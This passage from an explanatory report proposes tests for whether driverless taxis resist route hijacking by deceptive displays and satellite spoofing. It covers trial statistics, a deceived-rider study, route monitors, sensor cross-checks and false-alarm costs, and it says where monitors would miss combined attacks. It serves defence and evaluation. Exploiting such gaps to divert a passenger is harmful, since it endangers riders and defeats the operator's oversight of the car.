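The test needs an extra rule for the last attacker, because the car would be following its planner perfectly. The car should pass only if it asks the rider to confirm any new destination, or if staff who had no part in the change check it first.

The scenarios should include every combination of a commanded direction and a different direction chosen by the attacker, as well as shallow forks, neighbouring side streets and junctions without lane markings. Some routes should have one junction and others at least ten, since no experiment has shown whether an attacker can keep control through that many.

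The test should also include ordinary detours. Otherwise, a car could pass every attack trial by treating each detour as an attack and stopping, which would make it useless as a taxi. Xie and colleagues similarly point out that a model can look safe on dangerous instructions by ignoring every instruction, or look good on harmless ones by obeying everything.

### Why the car also has to drive without an attack

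Many driving models fail at turns even when nobody has tampered with the scene. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six published models on 269 turns in three realistic closed-loop simulators. The models passed 36 percent of the turns on average, while the recorded human drivers passed 88 to 100 percent, depending on the simulator. The most common failure was leaving the road or hitting something beside it, but one model didn't take the turn in 42 percent of its scored cases on one simulator. If testers had shown that model a patch and watched it drive straight on, they might have blamed the patch for a failure that would have happened anyway.

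Each attacked run therefore needs a matching run without the attack, from the same starting point. Each junction needs more than one such pair. When Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions, speeds or headings, most models had mixed results on between 23 and 41 percent of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others.

Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered the junction also made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had otherwise passed. An attacker may therefore need only a slight influence at the right moment to disrupt a turn, though running the car off the road doesn't send it along the attacker's chosen route.

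Gao and colleagues exclude turns that end for unrelated reasons, such as a collision caused by another vehicle. Testers should also exclude simulator crashes, which *Beyond Crash* counted as failed attacks, and report how many runs they excluded.

### What 300 clean trials would establish

If the car passed 300 independent attack trials without a failure, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 percent, by the same 3/*n* rule as for ordinary stop signs. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

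This bound applies only to the mixture of attacks tested. Dividing the trials equally among the five real attackers in the table would give each one 60 trials and a bound of about 5 percent. Repeated runs at the same place can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If there are ten runs at each of 30 junctions and the outcome never varies within a junction, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 percent.

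The unit of the trial also matters. If each trial covers one junction, a 1 percent failure rate would still give an attacker who tried at 20 junctions an 18 percent chance of at least one undetected diversion.

Most of the 300 trials would have to be run in simulation. About 30 more on a test track, using the production car with its monitor switched on, would show whether real cameras, satellite reception and delays change the result. Thirty track runs without a failure would be weak evidence by themselves, but testing on the track could reveal that the simulation was badly wrong.

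### A trial with riders who don't expect a diversion

Testers also need to know whether people notice a false route. In the GPS experiment, 38 of 40 drivers missed it, but they were driving a simulated truck. A better trial would put adults in real driverless cars and tell them that the study was about ride comfort and the on-screen information.

The researchers could run the test without attacking the car, by giving it a different route to a safe place while the screen still showed the original destination. This would measure the rider's attention separately from the car's resistance to deceptive images, without exposing anyone to a deceived driving model. Staff would track the car's position, and the rider could stop at any time.

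The deception raises an ethical problem because a rider who notices the diversion may think they are being abducted. An ethics committee would have to approve the plan. Participants should consent beforehand to the researchers withholding some details, and staff should explain the diversion as soon as a rider shows alarm. The researchers should also screen out people likely to find the experience traumatic.

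One group of 100 riders would see only the destination and arrival time. A second would see a live map of the authorised and actual routes, and a third would also get a spoken alert. Half of each group should know the area. Some rides should follow the normal route or take an announced detour, to show how often riders wrongly suspect a diversion. Each rider should experience only one diversion, because the drivers in the GPS trial may have become used to the false route when they drove it again.

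The test would mainly measure how far the car travels before the rider notices. It would separately measure how far the car travels before the rider acts, because some people may notice but say nothing, assuming the car knows better. Before revealing the test's purpose, the researchers could ask riders whether the car had gone the way they expected. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when a car should speak to its passengers, provides questions for judging the alert, including whether it interrupted riders unnecessarily, helped them understand the event and deserved their trust.

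If half of the 100 riders in a group noticed, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 40 to 60 percent. That's precise enough to show whether an alert makes a large difference.

### Comparing the path with the route

Route monitors already exist for taxis with human drivers. Uber's *always looking out* describes RideCheck, which was introduced in 2019 to detect crashes and unusually long stops and later expanded to detect unexpected routes. It uses satellite positioning and sensors in the driver's phone. Uber asks both the rider and the driver whether everything is all right and offers them emergency options. According to *Using Uber Safety Privacy Considerations for Survivors* (2023), they also get an automated call and can press a button to say whether the ride is going well.

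This shows that a company can monitor routes across a large service, but not how many diversions the monitor catches or how many detours it flags. A robotaxi operator has one advantage over Uber because its planner chooses the route and can record the reason for every change, whereas a human driver may take a shortcut without telling anyone.

A monitor also has to tolerate errors in the measured position. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used a running total for a related problem, and the same method would suit routes. At each step, the monitor takes the distance *r* between the car and its route, subtracts an allowance *b* for ordinary error and adds the result to the total *S*, which never falls below zero:

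*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *r* − *b*)

Suppose the monitor does this once a second, with an allowance of 5 metres and an alarm at 40. A car that takes a right-angled wrong turn at 10 metres per second triggers the alarm after three seconds, or 30 metres. At the 20-degree fork, the alarm comes after 60 metres, whereas the car would have to travel 88 metres to cross CARLA's limit. That is still beyond the proposed 50-metre limit, so the monitor would also need to identify which street the car is on. A constant position error of 4 metres never triggers an alarm, but an error of 10 metres between tall buildings would trigger one within nine seconds.

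### Cross-checks between sensors

The evidence for the cross-checks that *Beyond Crash* recommends is encouraging, but most of it concerns attacks on the car's positioning. Shen and colleagues compared the lane position seen by the camera with the position calculated from satellite signals, lidar and motion sensors. This detected all 562 attacks in recorded driving data, with no false alarms. On average, the car was less than half a metre off course when the attack was detected.

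*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses the front camera, speed, acceleration and rate of turn to describe the car's manoeuvre, such as a right turn, and compares it with the movement reported by the satellite receiver. On drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, the model correctly classified every simulated wrong-turn attack and caught between 88 and 93 percent of attacks that froze the reported position while the car kept moving. The researchers created the false positions in the data after the drives, and the paper was still under peer review.

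Neither method would necessarily detect JackZebra. When a display makes the car go straight instead of left, the camera, the motion sensors and the satellite receiver all correctly indicate that it went straight, so their readings conflict with the planned route but not with each other. Aldeen and colleagues exclude attacks that compromise the camera and attacks in which the camera and the satellite receiver agree on the manoeuvre.

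Cross-checks are still necessary, because a route monitor with a false position could report that a diverted car was on course. The two safeguards cover different attacks:

| Attack | Path compared with route | Sensors compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive display only | Should detect it | May find nothing wrong |
| False satellite position only | May find nothing wrong | Should detect it if the manoeuvres differ |
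| Both, with a false route that has similar turns | May miss it | May miss it |

The third case is difficult but possible. On the look-alike routes that Narain and colleagues computed, a vehicle could get as far as 30 kilometres from its true destination before satellite and motion checks raised an alarm. The attacker in their study had physical access to the vehicle and could also falsify its compass, which someone in the car ahead could not easily do. Narain and colleagues propose assigning routes that are hard to imitate. A robotaxi's route planner could favour streets with an unusual sequence of bends, but some trips would take longer.

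It would be better still if the driving model didn't take the wrong turn. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap* reports that training on several possible commands for the same junction made a range of models follow commands more reliably. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that its model, which was given fuller route information, had more than double the success rate of an older model, UniAD. A model that gives more weight to its route should be harder to divert, but neither paper tested this with a deceptive image.

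### Staff, riders and the stop button

Remote staff can use information that isn't in the camera image, such as recent complaints from the same street. They need to see the authorised route beside the actual one, because video of a car driving normally would reassure them even if it were on the wrong route. Waymo says on a help page that it monitors all its active cars and that roadside assistance will reach a stranded rider within a few minutes. Roadside assistance is useful once a car has stopped, but a moving car can complete a short diversion before help arrives.

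The message to the rider should say what happened and offer a choice, because a vague warning would be more frightening and less useful. For example, it could say, "The car missed a turn. It is finding a way back. Do you want to continue, speak to someone or stop?"

Testers should press the rider's stop control, such as Waymo's "Pull over" button, while the attack continues. The car uses its cameras to pull over, so the same display might affect where it stops. Testers should also check that the control works when the rider's phone has no signal.

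### Ten thousand false alarms a week

A monitor for rare attacks will mostly raise false alarms. Assume a fleet provides a million trips a week, about twice Waymo's number in October 2026. One trip in ten includes an ordinary change of route, and one in ten million involves an attack, or one every ten weeks on average. Apart from planned changes, the monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 1 percent of trips.

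A monitor that has only the original route flags all 100,000 rerouted trips and 1 percent of the other 900,000, which makes 109,000 alarms a week. If the planner logs its authorised changes and the monitor uses them, it flags only 1 percent of all 1,000,000 trips. That cuts alarms by about 91 percent, to 10,000 a week, but still leaves 100,000 false alarms for each attack.

Counting repeated deviations helps much more. In the table, the low figures assume 20 junctions per trip and independent errors. The high figures assume a one-in-ten chance that each error is followed by another, as might happen near an unmapped closure.

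| The monitor raises an alarm when the car | False alarms per week | False alarms per attack, if it catches them all |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the original route | 109,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Leaves the latest authorised route | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Does so twice in one trip | 47 to 1,000 | 470 to 10,000 |
| Does so three times in one trip | 0.14 to 100 | 1.4 to 1,000 |

A staged response is more sensible than waiting for a third deviation, which would miss shorter attacks and might come when the passenger is already in danger. After one deviation, the car would tell the passenger and alert staff. After two, staff would speak to the passenger. After three, the car would end the trip at a safe place unless staff could explain the deviations.

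The first stage would be affordable. If staff spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 weekly alarms, they would need about 333 hours a week, or eight full-time workers. Without the log of authorised changes, the company would need about 91 workers. Many of these alarms would also be useful even though nobody had attacked the car, because the operator should want to know when a software error makes a car miss its turn.

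### Is it worth the trouble?

The attack demands a lot of equipment and knowledge, so it makes sense to spend less on route hijacking than on ordinary crashes. CCAT's *Researchers urge ‘digital guardrails’ to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks* reports that University of Minnesota researchers warn criminals could target automated vehicles unless developers plan stronger protection now, but a warning isn't evidence that anyone has tried. The better argument for the test is that it would also find wrong turns caused by weak navigation, which are common in research models, so a route monitor would be useful even if nobody ever attacked a robotaxi this way.

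A criminal also has simpler options, such as standing in front of the car. A route monitor doesn't help a rider trapped this way, so an operator that can fund only one improvement should probably start with how it responds when people surround its cars. But a monitor would take few resources away from that work, since the operator already collects the data the monitor needs.

Alerts may frighten riders. At the assumed rate, one trip in 100 would include a message about a missed turn, and some people would imagine something worse. Silence can frighten riders too. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into a closed section of freeway, wrote that he thought he and his companion "were about to die", according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying*. The human trial could measure how much a message frightens riders by giving some of them a false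 alert on a normal trip.

The strongest objection is that stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. If the attacker is in the vehicle ahead, stopping could leave the passenger on a quiet street with that person. It could also block traffic. Shen and colleagues chose to stop the car in its lane after an attack because a car with a false position can't safely find the roadside, though they admitted that this wasn't ideal. A car deceived only by a display still has a correct position, so it could let the vehicle ahead leave, take a different street and continue to a busy place where staff can speak to the rider. The test should therefore score where and how the car stops, and an automatic stop shouldn't be enough to pass.

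Finally, a published test could help attackers by showing them which defences to expect. But JackZebra's code is already public, and an attacker could learn a lot about a monitor by taking rides and watching when it reacts. A regulator could publish the methods and results without the working images, as with a developer's own security evidence. The regulator should also keep the exact test locations secret and change them regularly, so that developers can't tune their cars to a few familiar junctions.
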